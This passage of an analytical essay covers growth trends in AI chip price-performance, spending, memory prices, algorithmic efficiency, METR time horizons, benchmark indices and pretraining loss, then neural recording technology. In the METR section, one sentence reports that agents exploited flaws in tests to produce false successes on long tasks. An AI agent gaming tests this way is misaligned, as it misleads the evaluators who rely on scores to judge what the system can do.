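Part of the gain comes from lower-precision arithmetic. Circuits that handle numbers with fewer bits are smaller and move less data, and AI models still work well despite the rounding errors. Epoch's older study used only 32-bit speeds, so it missed this gain. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 36% a year, and that new number formats and tensor cores (circuits specialised for multiplying blocks of numbers) improved performance further.

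For the 2026 study, Epoch multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The correction is incomplete, because a manufacturer can speed up one format more than the others. Nvidia rates the GB300 as 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 on 4-bit numbers but no faster on 8-bit ones. The GB300's advantage in Epoch's data, 2.33 against 1.76 on a scale where the H100 is 1, comes entirely from the 4-bit format. Measured on 8-bit numbers, the GB300 would have about 133 times the P100's performance, and the doubling time would be 2.0 years instead of 1.7. Chipmakers can't keep making such gains for long, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

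The studies also use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. When a chatbot writes a reply, the chip must read the model's active weights from memory for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, a chip serving few users at once does one or two operations per byte read, although it is designed for 200 to 300. Operators use more of the chip's capacity by processing many users' requests together.

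Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has improved more slowly than arithmetic. An Epoch summary reproduced on the Longterm Wiki gave doubling times of 4.1 years for bandwidth and 2.3 years for computing speed. Peak speed therefore overstates progress for work limited by memory bandwidth, but it can also understate progress in other cases. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and interconnect (the links between chips), both of which have improved a good deal in the newest systems.

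Purchase prices leave out costs such as electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* notes. Epoch used market prices, which include the seller's margin, for Nvidia's chips. For Google's and Amazon's, it used manufacturing and procurement costs, because those companies mostly used the chips themselves or rented them out. On these figures, Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside buyer would probably have found a smaller difference.

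Performance per dollar can rise because sellers reduce their markup, not only because chips improve. Epoch AI estimated that the components of AI chips from the four main American designers cost $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. According to its sales data, buyers spent about $120 billion and $196 billion on finished chips in those years, so components rose from roughly 18% of the price to 27%. Buyers got 91% more performance per dollar in 2025, but performance per dollar of components rose by only about 32%. A smaller markup would account for the rest. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover slightly different chips and one counts production while the other counts sales. If it is approximately right, a large part of the 2025 gain came from a lower markup, which can fall only so far.

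### Better chips and more money

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, has grown much faster than any chip has improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that for leading language models it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar bought 5/3.5 = 1.43 times as much computing as a year earlier, close to the 1.49 in the sales data.

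The cost of a training run depends on how much hardware it occupies and for how long. Epoch AI found that the length of runs grew 1.4-fold a year. If cost is proportional to both, the value of the hardware in use grew 2.5-fold:

5 ≈ 1.43 × 2.5 × 1.4

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm. Better performance per dollar accounts for 22% of the growth, more expensive hardware for 57% and longer training for 21%. The three rates come from slightly different sets of models, so these shares are approximate.

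In an earlier breakdown, Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, into faster chips (1.41-fold), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold). This seems to show a larger contribution from better technology, but some of the gain from faster chips comes from higher spending, because a faster chip can also be more expensive, as the P100 and GB300 show.

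Computing for all AI purposes, including running finished models, has grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed stock grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022. The amount sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues the growth of the stock will settle at the same rate. Epoch's quarterly sales data also make it possible to split the growth year by year:

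| What grew | Growth per year | Performance per dollar | Money spent on hardware | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, 2023 to 2024 | 3.8× | 1.2× | 3.1× | – |
| AI chips sold, 2024 to 2025 | 3.1× | 1.9× | 1.6× | – |
| AI chips sold, trend since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.7× | – |
| Training compute, since 2020 | 5× | 1.4× | 2.5× | 1.4× |

Higher spending accounts for about 85% of the growth in chip sales in 2024 but less than half in 2025, when Blackwell arrived and markups apparently fell. Over longer periods, spending has usually accounted for most of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. It also found that the performance of the largest AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, so spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in their performance.

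### Why spending meets its limits sooner

When price-performance doubles, the same budget buys twice as much computing, so computing can grow without taking a larger share of the economy. Doubling computing through spending alone takes twice the money and roughly twice the electricity and factory output.

Money for further growth in capital spending is already getting tight. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generated was growing by 23%. On these trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would require borrowing, selling shares or running down reserves. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. According to TrendForce,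 some cloud companies reported negative free cash flow in 2026.

These companies can borrow for years, but their spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would equal today's world economy in about nine years. Forecasters expect it to level off long before then. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the large cloud companies reaching $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then barely changing through 2030. If spending stayed flat, the amount of computing sold each year would grow only as fast as price-performance, by perhaps 50% a year instead of 150%.

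Leading AI companies can increase their computing faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI used an estimated 10–15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If the two largest developers together had 20% and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth after that would require spending to more than double every year.

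Electricity use has grown almost as fast as computing power. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. That capacity roughly tripled each year, while computing power quadrupled each year, and more efficient chips accounted for only the difference. If the tripling continued, OpenAI alone would need about 500 gigawatts by around the end of 2030, as much power as the whole United States uses on average. OpenAI forecasts slower growth, to a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

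The useful length of a training run is also limited. A run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so it can outperform a much longer run that started earlier. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and that the trend toward longer runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used still more chips.

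### The memory shortage of 2026

Factory capacity became the most visible limit in 2026, when computer memory grew several times more expensive. AI accelerators need stacks of fast memory next to the processor, and the servers around them need large amounts of ordinary working memory (DRAM). According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but manufacturers shipped only about 4% more bits, so the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold. It reached $1.90 per gigabit, nearly twice the price of server memory at the previous peak in 2018, though the two measures are not identical.

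Memory manufacturers could not increase production quickly because they had little room for new machines. I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* reported that Samsung and SK Hynix could expand their production lines only slightly, and that Micron was waiting for an American factory that would not open before 2027. Extra investment would add very little supply in 2026. A buyer's dollar bought much less memory, even though the technology had not gotten worse.

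The shortage affects AI budgets directly. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that their total capital spending will rise by another 50% in 2027. If so, their spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9% that year. The hourly price of renting a GPU also rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch.

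Epoch's price-performance series ends in 2025, before most of these increases. By then, the fast memory inside accelerators made up 63% of their component costs. If components made up 27% of a finished chip's price, this memory accounted for about 17% of the price. TrendForce says contract prices for this memory could rise by 70–140% in 2027. If chipmakers passed on only that extra cost, accelerators would cost 12–24% more, cancelling a quarter to a half of a typical year's improvement in price-performance.

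## AI software: efficiency, test scores and length of tasks

Better software also lets developers match last year's results with fewer operations on the same chips. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, improves about threefold a year, with a 90% interval from twofold to sixfold. At that rate, the compute needed halves every seven or eight months. The price-performance of AI chips has grown more slowly, at about 1.5-fold a year.

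### The same loss with less computing

The fixed result is usually a level of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. Doing this for every token, taking the negative logarithms and averaging them gives the loss:

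L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Another name for the same number is log-perplexity.

Loss falls as a power law when developers increase a model's size, its training data and its compute, a regularity that Weng (2026) reviews in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended this law to let each unit of size and data count for more as the years pass. In simplified form,

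L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens, t is the date in years, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. After t years, a developer can reach the same loss with e^(at) times fewer parameters and e^(bt) times fewer training tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^((a+b)t). Fitting the formula to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 gave an estimate that the compute needed halved about every eight months.

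This method assumes exponential improvement, so the fit yields a rate but is poor evidence that progress was exponential. The rate is also uncertain, because models grew larger over the same years in which algorithms improved, and the two effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time. The conference paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to between 64-fold and 1.5-fold improvement a year.

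Two other figures are close to the eight-month halving time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with a guess of fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold a year from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. These are equivalent to halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. But Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running finished models, not the efficiency of training them. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To reach the threefold estimate, they looked only at freely available models, to exclude the effects of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. Training and running a model can become more efficient at different rates, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

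Estimates of how fast later models catch up with earlier ones are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the compute needed to reach a capability level that an earlier model had already reached. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

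### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments on small models give a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained public model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years, in different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Each training run used up to 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the compute behind a leading model. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Threefold gains each year would have brought a 729-fold improvement over the same period.

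| Estimate | What became cheaper | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | training to a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running open models at a given score | 3× | 7.5 months |
| Patel and Han | training small models to a given score, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 13 months |
| MIRI | catching up with an earlier model | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

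Part of the gap may come from innovations that help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and other colleagues tested this idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but their small experiments and a literature survey could account for less than 100-fold. They then compared the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, which replaced it and underlies nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage widened as compute grew. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

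If so, a large share of past progress in algorithms depended on ever larger training runs and the spending behind them. Forecasters often multiply a threefold yearly gain in efficiency by a fivefold yearly increase in training compute to get a 15-fold yearly gain in "effective" compute. This may describe the past well enough, but efficiency might not keep tripling if training runs stopped growing.

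How much software progress would slow depends on how it is measured, according to Davidson (2026) in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the better model, so the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice because companies measure progress over short intervals, but they have not published the figures needed to check this.

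Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data instead of new algorithms, as it did in Patel and Han's experiments. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity, and that better designs may have helped mainly by making large training runs possible.

### METR's time horizon

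Efficiency describes the cost of a result. To measure what the best models can do, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of tasks. Its researchers give an AI agent well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they then fit a logistic curve to the agent's results, which one can write as

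P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and its growth has sped up. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, which describes a later update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a fit of about 129 days for models since 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158). METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*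 (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR warned that its older set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the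 agent had exploited a flaw in the test.

The time horizon has grown more slowly on tests where models must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models such as GPT-5.5 can then manage questions that take people about three minutes, and that this horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019.

Performance also drops on work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared published extrapolations of METR's trend with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times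 as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was testing projections more than METR's own measurements, but the gap is large enough to matter when the trend is used to predict when research will be automated.

### The same progress in points

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives progress a different shape. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, using a model that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. Each AI model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

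P = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The researchers chose a single scale for simplicity, although a model can be strong in mathematics and weak elsewhere. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are scaled to match.

On this scale, the best score has risen in a straight line. Epoch AI fitted a trend of 14 points a year to the record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier models had gained 6 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. The trend line gives 168 for the week of that issue, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. The new score is therefore about five months ahead of the trend and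 at the top of that interval, which suggests that progress may have sped up but is too little evidence to establish a new rate.

A straight line here and an exponential at METR can describe the same progress. Rewriting both formulas in terms of the odds of success, P/(1 − P), makes this plain:

METR: ln(odds) = β(ln h − ln t)

ECI: ln(odds) = α(C − D)

The two equations have the same form, except that METR's uses the logarithm of the time horizon where Epoch's uses capability. Adding a fixed number of points to C multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, and so does doubling h. Epoch reports the logarithmic quantity, which rises in a straight line, while METR reports the time horizon itself, which rises exponentially. Either group could convert its chart to the other shape without running more tests.

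Neither shape, therefore, shows how intelligence truly grows. Hours of human work have a practical meaning, which index points lack, but equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens any claim that steady doublings mean steady gains in ability. It doesn't account for the recent pace, however, since METR put GPT-5 at over two hours in 2025, already beyond the range where difficulty hardly changed.

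Several measures show a sudden acceleration in 2024 that a change of units couldn't have created. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in an index of results on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their newer training methods on that kind of problem. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 but for Anthropic's only in late 2025. On this reading, each company adopted the same improvement once, which gives less reason to expect the rate to keep rising.

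A model with a high score also doesn't necessarily do equally good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Exponential computing, linear results

Before the recent boom, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, examined progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each field. Multiplying computing power by a constant factor brought a roughly constant gain, so performance kept rising steadily only because computing power grew exponentially.

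This agrees with Felten's observation about chess and depends on the choice of units in the same way. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so if a player's rating rises linearly, their odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Errors in a weather forecast have more natural units, since a degree of temperature is the same size at every level of skill. The diminishing returns in forecasting are therefore harder to dismiss.

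The results of 2025 and 2026 partly fit the older pattern. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the ECI has risen by a steady number of points a year. But in 2024 that yearly gain more than doubled without a matching change in the growth of training compute. Around that time, developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and to let models compute for longer before answering. Thompson and his colleagues' finding therefore describes how existing methods respond to more computing, and a new method can increase the gain from each multiplication of computing power.

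### The drop in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

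Loss is an average of logarithms, so these slopes can be converted into probabilities. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of 17% a year in the second. Scaling laws instead predict that the fall in loss will slow down. If compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the removable part of the loss, L − E, shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss should fall by less each year.

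Something other than steady scaling must explain the turn, but it need not be a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sevenfold ratio comes from comparing a recovery with a stall. Over the whole record, the fitted loss fell by an average of about 0.045 a year. The slope for 2026 is three to four times that, which would still be fast, but it covers only nine months.

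The test data adds to the doubt because OpenAI's code is a narrow sample of text. A developer who trained a model on a larger share of code would lower this loss without an equal gain elsewhere. Mowshowitz adds that the sample is small, and that OpenAI divided text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, which can alter the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

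*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides a second series, Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

Even a perfect series of loss figures would cover only pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, and that much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o3 scores 18 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 153 with GPT-5.2, while its models' loss barely changed.

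## Recording from living brains: electrodes, microscopes and MRI

The second trend in Kurzweil's argument is brain scanning. In his letter to *Scientific American*, he expected the exponential gains in its resolution to speed up. He estimated that a generation of technology took five to eight years at the time, and he expected about a dozen generations over the next three decades.

"Brain scanning" covers several instruments that work on different physical principles. An electrode is a thin conductor that sits next to neurons and picks up their spikes, which are brief voltage pulses. It can time a spike to within a millisecond, but it records few neurons. A microscope can record many more, if the neurons contain a protein that glows when they are active and light can reach them. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner images a whole human brain from outside the skull, but each point in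 the image averages over thousands of neurons. Progress in one instrument implies little about progress in the others, so each needs its own estimate of doubling time.

### Counting neurons with electrodes

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published the best-known measurement of growth in the number of neurons recorded at once. As Musacchio recounts in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they collected 56 studies from about five decades, beginning with the single electrodes of the 1950s, and plotted how many neurons each had recorded simultaneously. The number grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years.

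This growth is exponential, but it multiplies the number of recorded neurons by only about 110 over 50 years. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors grows by a factor of about 34 million in the same time.

Stevenson and Kording predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Two years later, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, put the capacity of electrode arrays at about 250 neurons, two doublings short of the prediction. The prediction came true early, largely because of Neuropixels, a family of silicon probes. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, describe a shank 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section, with built-in amplifiers and roughly 1,000 to 10,000 recording sites, depending on the version. Researchers can now record up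 to a few thousand neurons by inserting several probes at once. Going from 250 neurons in 2013 to, say, 3,000 in 2025 takes 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 years.

Two re-analyses in 2021 also found faster growth. The neuroscience blog xcorr refitted the electrode data, which Urai and colleagues had extended, and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. A second model, which let the growth rate change over time, gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years (95% interval 3.5 to 3.7). Stevenson then redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. His lab's web page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, gives an average doubling time of about seven years over five decades.

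The choice of statistical model explains part of the difference. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts and weights every study equally. The blog's fit uses Poisson regression, which treats each count as a random tally with a typical error equal to its square root. That error is about 3 neurons (32%) for a recording of 10, but about 32 neurons (3%) for a recording of 1,000. Large recent recordings therefore dominate the fit, which shortens the estimated doubling time if growth has sped up.

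The same assumption makes the interval of 3.5 to 3.7 years implausibly narrow. Laboratories using the same technology differ by much more than 3%, because they choose different brain areas and insert different numbers of probes. The acceleration is more credible, since Stevenson found shorter doubling times too. It fits Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but a single improvement late in the record, such as Neuropixels, could also have produced it.

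### More neurons or faster recording

Microscopes now record more neurons than electrodes do. In calcium imaging, researchers give an animal's neurons a gene for a protein that brightens when calcium flows into the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. By 2021, according to Urai and colleagues, researchers had used this method to record a million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex.

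An estimate on xcorr puts the doubling time for imaging counts at a little under two years. Its author credited the phone and telecommunications industries with making good light sensors cheap. The estimate is less secure than the one for electrodes because the author had to fix one of the model's parameters by hand to make the calculation settle. The author also warned that new data could change the result greatly.

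This did not hold over the next few years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still put the most neurons anyone could record in a mouse at about a million, roughly 1% of its brain. Doubling every two years would have brought the record above four million. In larval zebrafish, which have small, transparent brains, researchers had already imaged about 80% of the neurons in 2013, and that was still the highest coverage of any animal in 2025. The report counts a recording as whole-brain only if it captures at least 90% of the neurons at once. Nobody had managed that in any species, even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

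Counting neurons ignores how often the instrument samples each one. The million-neuron recording took two samples a second, while a spike lasts about two thousandths of a second. Calcium levels also change too slowly to show exactly when a neuron fired. To include speed, Zanichelli and colleagues multiplied the number of neurons by the sampling rate:

data rate = neurons × samples per second, with the second factor capped at 200

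By this measure, the best recordings improved about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. The doubling time is therefore

T = 17 × ln 2 / ln 100 ≈ 2.6 years

which is growth of 31% a year. "About a hundredfold" is a round figure, and the doubling time would be 3.0 years for a 50-fold rise or 2.2 years for a 200-fold one.

A recent advance shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a protein that responds directly to a neuron's voltage rather than to calcium. Their microscope lights up one thin slice of the brain at a time. A mirror weighing a hundredth of a gram moves the focus through 30 slices and back about 200 times a second, and fast cameras photograph each slice. After discarding signals spoiled by the shadows of moving blood cells, the researchers kept between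 12,935 and 19,039 neurons per fish, at most about a quarter of the roughly 78,000 in the brain.

This is lower coverage than the 80% achieved in 2013. But the 2013 method, which Marblestone and colleagues describe, took 1.25 seconds to image the brain once, so recording 80,000 neurons gave about 64,000 samples a second. The new microscope gives 3.8 million samples a second, nearly twice as many as the million-neuron recording in the mouse. The 60-fold gain since 2013 amounts to a doubling every 2.2 years over 13 years, though this is based on only two data points.

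The 7.4-year and 2.6-year doubling times therefore don't contradict each other. The 7.4-year figure covers only electrodes, up to 2011, and counts only neurons. The 2.6-year figure covers a later period, combines the number of neurons with speed, and takes the best result from any instrument, so it includes the gain from switching to microscopes. Kurzweil would say that exponential trends continue through such switches, and in this case a successor to electrodes did arrive.

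The cap of 200 samples a second also favours microscopes. Marblestone and colleagues wanted 1,000 a second to time individual spikes. With a cap of 1,000, electrodes would have led in 2008 and would still be close to the lead in 2025. The improvement would be closer to tenfold, a doubling about every five years.

### From a mouse to a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Starting from a million, the number of doublings needed is

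log₂(86,000,000,000 / 1,000,000) = log₂ 86,000 ≈ 16.4

At 7.4 years each, they would take 121 years. The answer depends heavily on the trend:

| Trend | Doubling time | Years to reach 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 1950s to 2011 | 7.4 years | 121 |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's later estimates | 4.5–5.6 years | 74–92 |
| Electrodes, accelerating model | 3.6 years | 59 |
| Data rate, 2008 to 2025 | 2.6 years | 60, at 200 samples a second |
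| Imaging, 2021 estimate | about 2 years | 33 |
| Kurzweil's claim for brain scanning | 1 year | 16 |

The data-rate row includes 6.6 extra doublings because the sampling rate would also have to rise, from 2 to 200 samples a second. In the other rows, a neuron counts as recorded even if the instrument samples it only twice a second.

The 121-year figure also applies the electrodes' growth rate to a microscope's starting point. Electrodes starting from their own record of about 3,000 neurons would need 24.8 doublings, or 183 years at the older rate. All the rows depend on the rate staying the same for decades, although the mouse record barely changed between 2021 and 2025.

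The least realistic assumption is that researchers could do to people what they do to mice. The mice in these experiments carry an added gene and often have a window in place of the top of the skull. Researchers clamp their heads under a microscope that can image only the outer part of the brain. In people, researchers record single neurons in clinical settings, usually during treatment, and sample tiny volumes of the brain.

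Zanichelli and colleagues describe the challenge of the coming decade in mice as going from recording a million neurons to recording 100 million. That would require the number to double every 18 months, faster than any of the measured trends.

### What living tissue allows

Marblestone and colleagues examined the limits of each recording method in the mouse brain, which weighs half a gram and has about 75 million neurons. They treated their results as first approximations.

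Any device inside the brain gives off heat, which the blood has to carry away. They set the limit at a temperature rise of 2 °C. Ignoring other ways for heat to escape, the power that blood can remove is

P = ρ × C × f × ΔT × m

where ρ and C are the density and heat capacity of blood, f is the blood flow per gram of brain, ΔT is the temperature rise and m is the brain's mass. With their values, P is about 40 milliwatts, or half a billionth of a watt per neuron. To digitise every neuron's activity inside the brain on that budget, electronics would have to be 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as in 2013. Chips of the present type may have room for a further 200-fold improvement, so this is a demanding target but perhaps not an impossible one.

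Electrodes also have a short reach. A spike's voltage falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 28 micrometres of distance. If the signal right beside the neuron is S times as strong as the background noise, the electrode loses it at

r = 28 µm × ln S

For S = 100, typical of good equipment, r is about 130 micrometres, so a mouse brain would need at least 130,000 electrodes, each with about 800 neurons in range. Because r grows with the logarithm of S, cutting the noise tenfold would extend the reach only to about 190 micrometres.

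Software would then have to work out which neuron produced each spike, a step called spike sorting. Current programs could separate perhaps 10 neurons per electrode, which raises the requirement to 7.5 million electrodes. The theoretical limit may be about 100 neurons per electrode, which would lower it to 750,000. Even at that limit, a human brain would need 860 million electrodes. The largest implant that Marblestone and colleagues cited had 704 electrodes and was used in a macaque.

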